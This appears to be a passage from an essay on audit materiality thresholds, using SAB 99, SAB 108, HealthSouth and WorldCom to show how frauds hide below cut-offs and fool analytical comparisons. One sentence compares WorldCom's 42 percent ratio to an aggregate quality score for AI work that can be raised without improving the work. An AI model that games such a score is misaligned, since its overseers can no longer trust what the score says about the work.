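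- it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.

For instance, a company with sales of $400 million may have lost $100,000. Five percent of that loss is $5,000, which is too small to work as a threshold, so the auditor uses 0.5 percent of sales, or $2 million. Overstating income by $300,000 is far below that threshold, but it makes the loss appear as a $200,000 profit. An error in inventory can also be trivial compared with income and still hide that the company has broken the terms of a loan.

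In the other three circumstances, the error conceals an unlawful transaction, affects a part of the business that management has presented as important to future profits, or involves an item that the company can measure precisely. A company can look up what it owes a supplier but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost, so an error of the same size may matter in the supplier balance but be trivial in the lawsuit estimate.

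### Adding errors together, and errors made on purpose

Under SAB 99, the auditor judges each misstatement alone before judging all of them together, because errors can cancel out. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $5 million, its profit is correct, but investors who follow its sales are misled. SAB 99 therefore treats an error that is material by itself as material even when another error offsets it. It also calls for particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in an item that can be measured precisely.

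The staff regarded intent as evidence, though not proof, that an error is material. Their reasoning was that managers who falsify a figure to manage earnings presumably believe the difference will matter to investors. This is a good argument in the cases Levitt described, where the managers had no other reason to make the entry.

Even an immaterial entry can be illegal. US law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error is material. To decide whether a company may leave a small error uncorrected, SEC staff looked at its significance, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rule was. A company may be able to leave a clerical slip uncorrected, but almost never a small misstatement that senior managers use to manage earnings. An auditor who finds an illegal act must make sure that the board's audit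 committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

Staff bulletins such as SAB 99 are not Commission rules, and Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant at the time, said SAB 99 broke no new ground. It has lasted nonetheless, and the law firm Skadden's *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit* (2026) describes it as the SEC's framework for judging materiality in accounting cases. The new unit, which the SEC announced on 5 August 2026, will pursue accounting fraud and auditors' misconduct, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

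### Errors that build up over the years

An error can stay below the threshold every year and still grow large. If a company records $100,000 too much expense each year, and the excess accumulates as a liability it does not owe, the liability is overstated by $500,000 by the fifth year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), or SAB 108, uses a smaller example to explain the two ways companies had of measuring such an error.

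In the fifth year of a $100,000 annual error, the rollover method counts only the $100,000 that arose in that year's income, while the iron curtain method counts the $500,000 needed to correct the balance sheet. Both figures are below the overall materiality of $1 million. In year ten the iron curtain figure reaches $1 million, but the rollover figure remains $100,000, as it does every year.

Companies that used only the rollover method could let a false balance accumulate until removing it would distort a year's income. Some then concluded that the false amount should stay on the balance sheet forever. The iron curtain method can miss an error in the current year's income. If the company removes the whole $500,000 in year five, its balance sheet is correct, so the method shows no error. But $400,000 of the correction belongs to earlier years, so year five's expense is $400,000 too low.

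The staff said a company should measure errors both ways and adjust the accounts if either figure is material. If the adjustment would materially distort the current year, the company should correct the earlier years' figures instead. It can do this the next time it publishes them, without amending its old filings.

### How companies and auditors apply the threshold

When a company discloses an error that it considers immaterial, SEC staff sometimes write to ask for its reasoning, and the correspondence later becomes public. Acito and colleagues studied 108 such exchanges about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. Of the 76 companies that compared the error with their earnings, half reported an error of at least 23.7 percent of earnings in some period, and three quarters reported at least 7.9 percent. The SEC explicitly disagreed that the error was immaterial in only seven of the 108 cases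 and held to its objection in three.

These errors are not typical, because the SEC asked about only 4.2 percent of the immaterial corrections in the researchers' database and tended to choose large or complicated ones. Some of the percentages are also high because earnings were close to zero or abnormally low, which explained about half of the periods above 5 percent that the researchers could check. Managers called a benchmark abnormally low in 69 periods. Between 17 and 26 percent of those claims looked doubtful when the researchers compared the figure with other years, but the SEC challenged none of them.

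In SAB 99, the SEC staff explained how circumstances can make a small error material, but the companies in these exchanges mostly cited circumstances to argue that a large error was immaterial. In about 41 percent of cases, they conceded that at least one of SAB 99's nine factors counted against them, usually because the item could be measured precisely, but still called the error immaterial.

The auditors' own thresholds are harder to observe, because US auditors do not publish them. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, obtained them from PCAOB inspection files covering 2,150 companies and 4,284 annual audits between 2005 and 2015. Thresholds varied widely around 5 percent of pre-tax income. Income, revenue and assets together explained about 90 percent of the variation in dollar amounts, and their relative weights changed with the company's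 circumstances. The researchers inferred that auditors do more than apply a rule of thumb. That seems right, but the 90 percent figure is weak evidence, because almost any method would give large companies larger thresholds than small ones.

When auditors set thresholds near the high end of the normal range, they worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients more often had to restate their accounts later. The fewer hours are expected from the sampling formula. The link with restatements is more worrying, though it does not prove that loose thresholds caused them.

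Other studies suggest that companies still take advantage of the leeway below the threshold. According to *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* (2013), companies that would otherwise have missed analysts' forecasts were more likely to reduce their tax expense when the reduction was smaller than typical audit thresholds. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper examined corrections that auditors proposed but management declined to record. They linked these waived corrections to incentives to meet earnings targets and to material misstatements.

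Managers also have a reason to call an error immaterial after they have published it. A company that finds a material error in an earlier year's accounts must formally restate them and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. If the error was immaterial to that year, the company can revise the old figures without that warning, in what accountants call a "little r" restatement. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reported that "little r" restatements rose from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020.

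Some people attribute the rising share of quiet revisions mainly to better controls and audits, which would leave fewer large errors to find. The total number of restatements did fall every year from 2013 to 2020. But the share would also rise if companies became more lenient in judging their own errors. Thomson Reuters' *Top SEC Accountant Continues Focus on Materiality Assessment of Financial Reporting Errors* reports a warning that this judgment could be biased, since a formal restatement may force executives to repay part of their compensation.

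### A fixed line or judgement

People who favour a numerical threshold point out that judgement gives inconsistent results. The evidence before the FASB in 1980 included a study that found no uniformity in auditors' materiality decisions. A threshold also helps an auditor resist a client who presses her to let an error pass, and it saves the cost of arguing over trifles. SEC chairman Harold Williams said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". The cost of trivial detail still concerns the SEC, which in January 2026 was seeking comment on how to keep immaterial information out of companies' disclosures (EY, 2026). Courts have sometimes relied on percentages too. In *Parnes v. Gateway 2000*, a federal appeals court held that an alleged overstatement of $6.8 million was immaterial because it was only 2 percent of the company's assets.

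The first objection to a percentage threshold is that the cut-off depends on what the percentage is applied to. Some companies in the SEC correspondence applied 5 percent to both earnings and assets. For the median company in the sample, that would give a cut-off of $3 million for earnings and $84 million for assets. The second objection is that managers who know the cut-off can keep their entries below it, as staff at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, did with their auditor's threshold.

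The best rule is probably a numerical threshold that judgement can lower but not raise. The FASB noted that existing numerical guidelines usually worked this way, since they required disclosure above a certain size without declaring anything smaller immaterial. Errors above the threshold would need correction whatever circumstances management cited, and the auditor could still object to a small error that hid a loss. This would remove the excuses that the SEC accepted so readily. The threshold would need a sensible base for years when profit is near zero, such as average earnings over several years. The rule would also require some corrections that made no difference to anyone, but that seems reasonable when the people judging an error are often those who made it.

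### One scale and a known reader

A monetary threshold works only if errors can be added on one scale, and in accounts they mostly can. A dollar of nonexistent inventory and a dollar of omitted expense each overstate pre-tax income by a dollar, so the auditor can add them and compare the total with a $1 million threshold. An AI coding agent's errors have no common unit, so a misleading comment and a security flaw cannot simply be added together.

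Even in accounts, no single measure captures the size of every error. In one of the seven cases where the SEC explicitly disagreed, a company had reported restricted cash, which it was not free to spend, as ordinary cash. The error did not affect earnings, but Acito and colleagues calculated that it equalled 93 percent of the cash balance. The SEC asked for a formal restatement. The company labelled its figures "revised" instead, and the SEC took no further action.

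Setting a threshold also requires knowing who the reader is. Auditors can base theirs on pre-tax income because they have in mind an investor who is deciding whether to hold the company's shares, and they assume this investor cares about profit. They have had little feedback on whether their thresholds suit such investors. According to *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022), the UK's Financial Reporting Council was the first standard-setter to make auditors publish their thresholds. But Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers still knew little about how readers judge the levels auditors choose.

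Other readers may need a different threshold. Someone who wants to buy one division of the company might find the same audited accounts in the seller's files. If the division's true profit is $2 million, the accounts could overstate it by nearly half without the error reaching the $1 million threshold that the auditor set for the whole company.

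## HealthSouth and entries kept below the auditor's threshold

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, ran about 1,800 surgery centres, rehabilitation clinics and other healthcare facilities. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, filed against the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy, on 19 March 2003, alleged that they had overstated earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. It also alleged that the accounting staff knew how large an entry had to be before the auditors, Ernst & Young, asked about it, and kept their false entries smaller.

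By October 2003, 15 former HealthSouth officers, including all five of its past chief financial officers, had pleaded guilty to federal charges. Scrushy denied any part in the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, but a judge in a civil case held him liable in 2009. The complaint's statements about who ordered what are therefore allegations, but nobody seriously disputes that the accounts were false.

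### How the entries worked

According to the SEC, HealthSouth's senior accountants compared the company's real earnings each quarter with the figure stock analysts expected. They called the shortfall the "hole" and the false entries that filled it "dirt". Most of the dirt went through an account called the contractual adjustment. A clinic might bill $1,000 for a treatment when the patient's insurer will pay only $600. The company records the $1,000, subtracts an estimated adjustment of $400, and reports $600 of revenue. If an accountant cuts the adjustment to $350, revenue and profit rise by $50 without any extra treatment. Because the adjustment is an estimate, an auditor has few documents to check it against.

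The $50 also has to appear on the balance sheet, and no insurer will pay it. The SEC alleged that from at least 1999 the staff invented matching fixed assets, labelled "AP Summary", in the books of many facilities. They passed the amounts through several intermediate entries to make them hard to trace. They varied the amounts between facilities, because equal ones would have looked suspicious, and kept the addition at each facility below the auditors' threshold.

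The SEC compared the company's actual and reported income before taxes and minority interests:

| Period | Actual | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | loss of $191 million | $230 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million |
| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million |

It estimated that the company's assets in the third quarter of 2002 were overstated by about $800 million, or 10 percent of the total. The SEC's later *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against five of the accounting staff alleges at least $1.4 billion of false assets in mid-2002, including about $1 billion of fixed assets and more than $300 million of cash. At Scrushy's trial, a forensic accountant from PricewaterhouseCoopers put the whole fraud at $2.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Describes Doctoring of Numbers at HealthSouth*. He testified that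 the facilities had sent accurate results to headquarters, where accountants changed them.

False income of this size can also make an audit less strict. An auditor who set overall materiality at 5 percent of HealthSouth's reported income for 2001 would have used a threshold of $21.7 million, instead of the $450,000 based on its true income.

### How low the threshold was

The SEC did not publish the auditors' threshold. The best-known figure comes from Michael Vines, who worked in the fixed-assets department until May 2002 and whose congressional testimony is printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1* (2004). He said his supervisor had told him to move expenses of between $500 and just under $5,000 into asset accounts. This raises the current year's profit by spreading the expense over several years. A $4,000 repair bill normally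 reduces that year's profit by $4,000, but if the company records it as an asset with a ten-year life, it reduces profit by only $400 a year. Vines said the auditors paid no attention to items under $5,000. When a congressman asked how they could have missed more than a billion dollars of such transfers, he replied that they looked at individual costs instead of overall costs.

A billion dollars in amounts below $5,000 would take more than 200,000 entries, and $5,000 may not be the threshold the SEC had in mind. Vines described real bills recorded in the wrong account, while the "AP Summary" assets did not exist. The SEC alleged that the false additions to one manager's accounts sometimes came to nearly $80 million a quarter. That is about $44,000 per facility if spread evenly over 1,800 facilities, too much for a single addition at each to stay under $5,000. James Lamphron, the Ernst & Young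 partner in charge of the audit from 2000, raised a similar doubt at the second hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 2*, 2004). He said a former HealthSouth executive who had pleaded guilty had indicated, through a lawyer, that Vines's transfers were not how the fraud was done.

Vines had warned the auditors. In mid-2002, after leaving the company, he emailed Ernst & Young and named three accounts from which HealthSouth had moved expenses into asset accounts. The auditors told management about the email, let it investigate first, and then asked it for lists of the transfers in two months of 2001. According to the committee's staff, the lists for two of the three accounts included no items from Vines's main business unit, and in the third the auditors tested none of that unit's items below $5,000. Wayne Dunn, the senior manager on the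 audit, said the email had mentioned no amounts, so they had no reason to look specifically at small ones. Lamphron added that they had tested all the divisions, and that Vines believed his colleagues in the other regions were making the same transfers.

The auditors also worked from poor evidence. Vines gave the committee ledger pages on which bills from a carpet firm and a sprinkler company reappeared as the cost of internet software. Lamphron agreed that these would have shown something was wrong, but said the company's lists had not included them.

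### Drawing a false item and recognising it

Auditors can catch honest errors with little work by examining only the items above a cut-off, because a few large items often hold most of an account's dollars. This is safe if the items below the cut-off total less than the tolerable misstatement, which the auditor can check by adding them up. If HealthSouth's staff hid even a fraction of the alleged $1 billion of false fixed assets in items below the cut-off, the untested items totalled far more than any tolerable misstatement the auditors could have justified.

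Suppose a company with $10 million of assets has invented $1 million of them, the same 10 percent that the SEC first alleged at HealthSouth. If the auditor examines only items of $5,000 or more, the company can hide the full $1 million in 250 false items of $4,000 each. If she instead draws 60 random dollars, as in monetary-unit sampling, she should expect six of them to be false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8 percent, no matter how small the false items are.

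Ernst & Young's testing of HealthSouth's cash left a similar gap. The company had more than 2,600 cash accounts, and Lamphron testified that the auditors sent confirmation requests for about 50, choosing the largest and most active. He considered this well within industry practice. But an auditee who knows how the auditors choose accounts can record false cash in the ones they won't confirm.

The auditors did question at least one false asset. Vines believed this happened during the 2001 audit, while the SEC placed it in the audit for 2000. According to Vines, his supervisor searched the company's payment system for a real invoice of about the right amount, scanned it and altered it on her computer. The invoice was for a purchase in Massachusetts, but the false asset was supposed to be in Kansas. The company gave the auditors the altered invoice to support the entry. The SEC also alleged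 that when the auditors asked for a list of a facility's fixed assets, the staff replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset that the facility did not have.

The 99.8 percent is therefore only the chance of drawing a false item. If the auditor recognizes one forgery in ten, her chance of noticing any in 60 draws is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45 percent.

The auditor also needs to sample from the right population. In the Department of Justice's *Information*, a document charging four of the accounting staff, prosecutors alleged that when auditors or prospective buyers asked for a unit's records, the staff produced versions without the false entries. A random sample from those versions would contain none of the false entries. To guard against this, the auditor has to add up the records she receives from all the facilities and compare the total with the published balance sheet before she draws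 her sample.

Lamphron told the committee that if his team had asked for another document, the company would probably have forged that too. That fairly describes what happened with the invoice, but it applies mainly to documents the company could produce itself. If an auditor had visited the facility to see the Kansas asset, the conspirators would have needed something there to show her. They would have needed an outside accomplice if she had written to the supplier at an address she found herself.

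Ernst & Young sued HealthSouth in March 2005, claiming that executives had faked documents to deceive the auditors (Accounting Today, *E&Y Files Suit Against HealthSouth*). HealthSouth sued in return, accusing the auditors of either intentionally ignoring the fraud or negligently missing it (*HealthSouth, former auditor sue each other*, 2005). The Alabama Supreme Court eventually ruled against HealthSouth (Alabama Public Radio, *Court Rules Against HealthSouth In Auditor Dispute*, 2014).

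### When the auditee reacts to the audit

The sampling formulas assume that the errors in a ledger are fixed before the auditor arrives. That is reasonable for clerical slips, because where a bookkeeper makes them doesn't depend on where the auditor will look. Staff at HealthSouth allegedly placed errors based on the audit plan, in which case the assumption would not hold.

Economists study this kind of problem with inspection games. In the simplest version, an auditee gains *g* from a false entry if nobody notices it and pays a penalty *p* if the auditor catches it. An honest entry brings nothing extra. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected gain from cheating is

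(1 − d) × g − d × p

This is zero when d = g / (g + p), and cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is any higher. Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9. Then the break-even chance is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent:

| Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.0 |

An auditor can deter this auditee without checking everything, but the chance of detection has to be at least 10 percent wherever he could place a false entry. If it is 20 percent in one account and zero in another, the average is 10 percent, but he can cheat in the second account and keep the full gain. A known cut-off is an extreme case because detection may be nearly certain above it but is impossible below it.

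Forgery means the auditor has to test more entries. Her chance of detecting a false entry is the chance that she selects it multiplied by the chance that she recognises it as false. If she recognises half the forgeries, she has to select 20 percent of the entries to have a 10 percent chance of detection. If she recognises one in ten, she has to examine every entry to reach the same 10 percent, which only makes the auditee indifferent. If she recognises fewer than that, no amount of testing entries this way will deter him, and she needs better evidence.

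The auditor has incentives too. Suppose a test costs her 1 and always exposes a false entry, while missing one costs her 50 in lawsuits and lost reputation. If the auditee cheats less than 2 percent of the time, her expected loss from not testing is less than 1, so she saves money by skipping the test. But if she never tests, he will cheat. In equilibrium, she tests 10 percent of the time and he cheats 2 percent of the time, and neither can do better by changing course. The 2 percent depends only on the auditor's costs, so a harsher penalty for fraud would lead her to test less without making him cheat less, unless a professional standard or her firm's policy required her to keep testing.

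John Fellingham and Paul Newman (1985) developed a richer version of this argument in *Strategic Considerations in Auditing*. In their model, the auditee chooses how much effort to put into preventing material errors, and the auditor decides whether to extend her tests before giving an opinion. For some combinations of costs, neither has a single best choice, and both randomise in equilibrium. This is a problem for the audit risk model, in which the auditor first assesses inherent risk and then chooses her tests. If the auditee can foresee those tests, the risk depends partly on them. A low assessment can then lead the auditor to test less, which gives the auditee less reason to prevent errors and makes the risk higher than assessed.

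Kendall Bowlin (2011) examined this weakness in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*. Participants playing auditors divided limited resources between accounts with different risks of misstatement, while others played managers who could exploit their choices. The auditors concentrated on the accounts that looked risky and were not sensitive enough to the chance that a manager would misstate the accounts that looked safe. When prompted to think about the manager's likely strategy, they paid more attention to the low-risk accounts. The experiment did not measure how often managers do this in practice, but it suggests that auditors may not think of it unless prompted.

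The simple game leaves out that false assets stay on the balance sheet until someone removes them, which probably mattered at HealthSouth. Auditors get another chance to find them every year. With an independent 10 percent chance of detection each year, a fraud would have a 48 percent chance of surviving seven audits. If the auditors used the same cut-off every year, a fraud kept below it could survive all seven. The threat of detection is most useful before the first false entry, because after that the old entries can still expose the people involved, which makes it difficult for them to stop. The SEC alleged that senior staff told one manager they would put the false entries in her accounts only temporarily, and that the practice then became regular.

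### Unpredictable tests and journal entries

Auditors can reply that the standards now address much of this. The PCAOB requires them to include an element of unpredictability in their procedures. It suggests selecting items smaller than those they usually test, testing accounts they would otherwise have skipped, changing the timing of the work, and arriving unannounced. It also requires them to test journal entries, the records through which accountants add and adjust amounts in the ledger, because managers can use them to override controls. For example, auditors should look for entries by people who do not normally make them and for entries at the end of a period with little explanation. The AICPA introduced similar requirements in a 2002 fraud standard, too late for most of the audits at HealthSouth. Lamphron told the committee that Ernst & Young had adopted many of the standard's provisions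 early, that same year.

A test of journal entries might well have found this fraud, because the entries were made at unusual times even when their size was ordinary. Prosecutors alleged that the staff made them in about the third week after each quarter ended. Diana Henze, who ran the process that combined the company's accounts, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that senior accountants would meet after she had finished and then ask her to reopen the books. Earnings would jump to the figure analysts expected, and she could not recall an adjustment that lowered them.

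In late 1999 Henze complained to the compliance department and explained which searches to run on the accounting system. The compliance director ran them and found large entries of the kind Henze had described, but she had no access to the supporting documents. Her superior later told her that he had looked into the complaint and closed the case. In December 1999 the auditors asked both of them about complaints that might affect the accounts and, according to Lamphron, heard nothing about Henze's. Richard Dandurand, the Ernst & Young partner in charge at the time, acknowledged that he had not reviewed the complaint log himself. The auditors could have run similar searches without knowing about her complaint, and a $5,000 cut-off on individual assets would not have prevented them from doing so.

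Finding an odd entry does not by itself uncover a fraud. In 1998, when Henze first asked about the jump in earnings, her supervisor said the company had reversed some excess reserves, and she thought this reasonable. An auditor might have accepted the same answer, or a forged document supporting it.

The unpredictability requirement is also weaker than the inspection game implies it should be. It requires an element of surprise but sets no minimum chance of selection for each item. An auditor can meet it by adding a few small items of her own choosing, but a manager who has watched her for several years may still guess which accounts she will skip. Random selection by the dollar is more reliable because even the auditor does not know in advance which items will be selected.

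The best plan is probably to draw part of the sample at random from everything and direct the rest by risk. This makes the sample somewhat less efficient at finding honest errors, which cluster in accounts that look risky, but the loss is fairly small. If the auditor uses only 20 of her 60 selections for random dollars, and 10 percent of the assets are false, she still has an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one of the false items, wherever the auditee has put them.

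## WorldCom and the limits of analytical procedures

In an analytical procedure, an auditor tests a total by comparing it with a figure she has worked out from other data, without examining the entries behind it. The method costs little and can reveal missing items that no sample of ledger entries would contain. Under the audit risk model, a good result also allows her to test fewer entries. But at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, managers hid billions of dollars of expenses, and such comparisons did not reveal it because the false entries kept the figures in line with earlier ones.

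### Expected rent in four steps

For example, an auditor might test the year's rental income of a company that lets offices in three buildings. She first forms an expectation by multiplying each building's floor area, taken from the architect's plans, by the rent per square metre in the signed leases. Next she decides how large a difference she will accept without an explanation, say $300,000. She then compares her figures with the ledger and looks for evidence of what caused any larger difference.

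| Building | Floor area | Rent per m² | Expected | Recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 m² | $300 | $3.0m | $3.6m | +$0.6m |
| Centre | 20,000 m² | $200 | $4.0m | $3.6m | −$0.4m |
| South | 20,000 m² | $150 | $3.0m | $3.0m | 0 |
| Total | 50,000 m² | | $10.0m | $10.2m | +$0.2m |

An auditor who compared only the totals would find a difference of $200,000 and stop. The figures for each building show two differences above $300,000. Centre had empty floors for part of the year, which she can check against the tenants' termination letters. North was full at the agreed rents, so the extra $600,000 may be invented, and the lost rent at Centre offset most of it in the total.

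Splitting the year into months helps in the same way. A false entry of $300,000 in December is 3 percent of the year's expected rent but 36 percent of that month's.

The expectation's typical error also has to be smaller than the difference the auditor wants to detect. If her estimate of the total is typically off by 5 percent, or $500,000, a threshold of $300,000 will often raise a false alarm. Estimating each building separately reduces this problem because the errors partly cancel out. If each estimate is typically off by 5 percent, and the errors are unrelated, her total is typically off by only about $290,000.

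An auditor can estimate a building's rental income from the architect's plans and the leases. The bookkeeper who records the rent can't change the plans, and the tenants have their own copies of the leases. Last year's rental income would be a more convenient starting point, but it comes from the same ledger as the figure the auditor is testing.

### How WorldCom held its costs at 42 percent

WorldCom grew by buying other companies, and its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had promised investors continued growth. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), three new directors who investigated the company for its board, found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002. Their *Report of Investigation* says that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed the fraud.

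Most of the entries concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. These made up about half of its expenses, and investors tracked them as a percentage of revenue. In 1999 and 2000 the accountants reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, mainly by drawing down accruals, amounts set aside for unpaid bills. By the end of 2000 they had nearly used up the accruals.

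Sullivan and the controller, David Myers, still wanted line costs back at 41 percent of revenue, their level in the first quarter of 2000. On 17 April 2001, with the latest quarter heading for about 50 percent, the managers responsible for line costs reported that they could not reach that target. Three days later the accounting staff cut line costs by $771 million. They eventually recorded $544 million of this as assets, as if the company had used the money to build something, and took the other $227 million from an accrual. On 26 April WorldCom announced line costs of $4.108 billion, or 42 percent of revenue. Without the cut, line costs would have been $4.879 billion, or 50 percent of the implied revenue of about $9.8 billion.

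The staff made similar transfers in each of the next four quarters, for a total of about $3.5 billion. In three of the five quarters they turned a loss into a profit:

| Quarter | Line costs moved to assets | Reported pre-tax income | Without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2001 | $560 million | $159 million | loss of $401 million |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | $841 million | $401 million | loss of $440 million |
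| First quarter 2002 | $818 million | $240 million | loss of $578 million |

Sullivan later argued that the company could defer the cost of unused network capacity until customers began to use it. But Beresford and colleagues found no calculation of unused capacity that matched the transfers. They wrote that the only consistent effect of the entries was to produce a ratio of 42 percent.

### What Arthur Andersen compared

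WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, relied mainly on the company's controls and did little testing of individual entries. It also compared items in the accounts with the previous quarter and with the same quarter a year earlier, and it took the absence of unusual changes to mean that no more work was needed. For two quarters of 2001, it made these comparisons partly with software. The partner in charge told Congress that the software had given no indication that more work was necessary.

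Andersen's staff sometimes used the program wrongly, for example by comparing the whole company's figures for one quarter with its main division's figures for another. Correct use might not have helped much, because the figures for 2000 were also false. Managers had reduced line costs in both of the periods Andersen was comparing, using a different method in each.

Industry conditions should have pushed up WorldCom's line costs as a percentage of revenue. The company had signed long, fixed-rate leases for network capacity, but traffic fell short of its forecasts and competition forced prices down. If line costs stay the same and revenue falls by 10 percent, a ratio of 42 percent rises to almost 47 percent. At Sprint, a competitor, line costs averaged over 49 percent of revenue in this period. An auditor who applied 49 percent to WorldCom's revenue for the first quarter of 2001 would have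 expected line costs of about $4.8 billion, roughly $700 million more than the company reported.

Comparing WorldCom with one competitor would not have proved anything. WorldCom told investors that its acquisitions had made its network cheaper to run, which could have explained a seven-point gap. But Andersen would have had to ask for evidence of those savings. Because it expected little change and found little, it had no difference to investigate.

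WorldCom's staff altered other figures that might have raised questions. In September 2001 managers had the year's line cost budget cut retroactively by $2.7 billion, which removed the gap between budgeted and reported costs. The staff prepared a special version of the third-quarter revenue report for Andersen. They moved $211 million of head-office adjustments into the sales regions, spread it over three months so that September would not stand out, and added a few million dollars where a region's revenue was declining. They also adjusted two balances in a schedule of reserves to the levels Andersen had earlier suggested were appropriate.

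Andersen may also have seen too little detail. After a meeting with the auditors in mid-2001, a finance manager wrote to her superiors that her team had shown only quarterly line costs because the monthly figures had not yet stabilized. She later told the investigators that her message did not describe the meeting accurately and that Andersen had received everything it sought.

### The ledger Andersen never searched

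Andersen repeatedly asked for access to the computerised general ledger, and WorldCom refused. Managers also turned down requests for detailed records and for conversations with certain employees. Andersen asked every quarter for a list of significant entries made at head office after the books had closed, but its files contain no such lists. Andersen apparently never told the board's audit committee that management was restricting its work.

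In June 2001 Andersen's team met to think of ways management could commit fraud. The team identified recording expenses as assets as a significant risk, but thought it unlikely and decided that the existing tests covered it. Those tests sampled authorised construction projects, so they could not include the transferred line costs, which had no authorisations. In August, when Andersen sent over its plan for testing construction accounts, WorldCom's staff moved the first quarter's $544 million out of those accounts. They divided nearly all of it into ten fictitious assets of exactly $54.4 million each.

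A sample drawn from all recorded capital spending would have been much more effective. The $544 million was 24 percent of the capital spending that WorldCom reported for the first quarter of 2001, so a random sample of ten dollars would have had a 94 percent chance of including at least one false dollar. The investigators found no documents supporting the transfers. The staff might have forged some if Andersen had asked, but they would have had to invent a construction project to do so.

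Andersen also overlooked a discrepancy in its own files. One record showed that WorldCom had moved $2.7 billion from construction to finished assets in the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from the company showed $5.6 billion. The investigators thought it very possible that line costs explained part of the difference, but could not confirm this.

WorldCom's managers clearly deceived Andersen. The account of Andersen's reasoning is incomplete because its staff refused to speak to the board's investigators, though the bankruptcy court's examiner, Dick Thornburgh, interviewed six of them. He concluded in his *Third and Final Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2004) that WorldCom had potential malpractice or negligence claims against Andersen over its audits for 1999 to 2001, but he took no position on whether to pursue them. The managers' concealment does not excuse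 Andersen for accepting WorldCom's refusals, because Andersen knew about the refusals.

### How the internal auditors found the entries

WorldCom's internal audit department, under Cynthia Cooper, came close to finding the entries in late 2001. During a review of capital spending, the department received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate" for the first three quarters, compared with $2.9 billion for the division that ran the whole network. An internal auditor asked what the money was for. In its final report, the department put "Corporate" at $174 million and noted in a footnote that the figure excluded line costs, among other things.

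The department returned to the subject in May 2002. When it asked why reports of capital spending disagreed, a finance director attributed part of the gap to "prepaid capacity", a term the internal auditors had apparently never heard. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she went ahead. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got access to the journal entries and quickly found the transfers, which were very large and in round numbers. On 17 June Myers admitted that he had no support for them, and eight days later WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts.

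Robert Pierson, a manager on the operating side, had found the same entries in May after about ten minutes of searching. He had reason to look because his division planned to spend $2.4 billion in 2002, while the company had told analysts to expect about $5 billion. Some suppliers may have noticed the gap too, since sales representatives from Nortel, which sold network equipment, had complained that they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's reported spending.

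An outside auditor could have compared WorldCom's reported capital spending with the sales records of its main suppliers, such as Nortel. Sullivan could not change those records the way he could change WorldCom's budget.

### When the auditee knows the expected figure

If an auditor expects this quarter's ratio to match last quarter's, a manager who reports the same ratio will pass the test whether he has hidden $10 million or $1 billion. Random sampling, by contrast, is more likely to detect a larger fraud, because the ledger contains more false dollars for the auditor to draw.

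A manager can mislead an auditor while trying to mislead someone else. WorldCom aimed its 42 percent figure mainly at investors, but the figure also satisfied Andersen because Andersen used the same benchmark. An aggregate quality score for AI work has a similar weakness if developers can tune a system to raise the score without improving the work.

Auditors can protect themselves by basing their expectations on data the company cannot edit, and by deciding in advance which way a figure should move. If costs are rising across the industry but flat at the company, the auditor should investigate the difference. A steady figure needs explaining only when outside evidence points to a change. A landlord with ten-year leases, for example, should report much the same rent each year.

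### Examining every entry

Software can now do for every entry in a ledger what Morse and Pierson did by hand. It can match each sale with an order, a shipping record and a payment, or list the entries that staff made after the end of a quarter without an authorisation number. Auditors call this technology-assisted analysis. Because the software checks every entry, it eliminates sampling risk.

Non-sampling risk remains because the software only compares one record with another. It would have matched the forged invoices and shipping papers at McKesson & Robbins, and it cannot detect a sale that is missing from all the files. The auditor still needs evidence from outside the company that the files are complete and genuine.

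The software can also produce more exceptions (items that break one of its rules) than auditors have time to investigate. If a company has 2 million sales, 200 of them false, a matching rule might flag 180 of the false ones, a very good result, but also 10,000 honest ones. At half an hour each, the exceptions would take about 5,100 hours to investigate, about a third of the roughly 15,000 hours that Andersen's team spent on the whole WorldCom audit for 2001.

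The auditor could take a random sample of 60 flagged sales. Fewer than 2 percent of them are false, so she would have a 66 percent chance of drawing at least one false sale, compared with 0.6 percent if she sampled 60 of all the sales. She would still miss the fraud about a third of the time.

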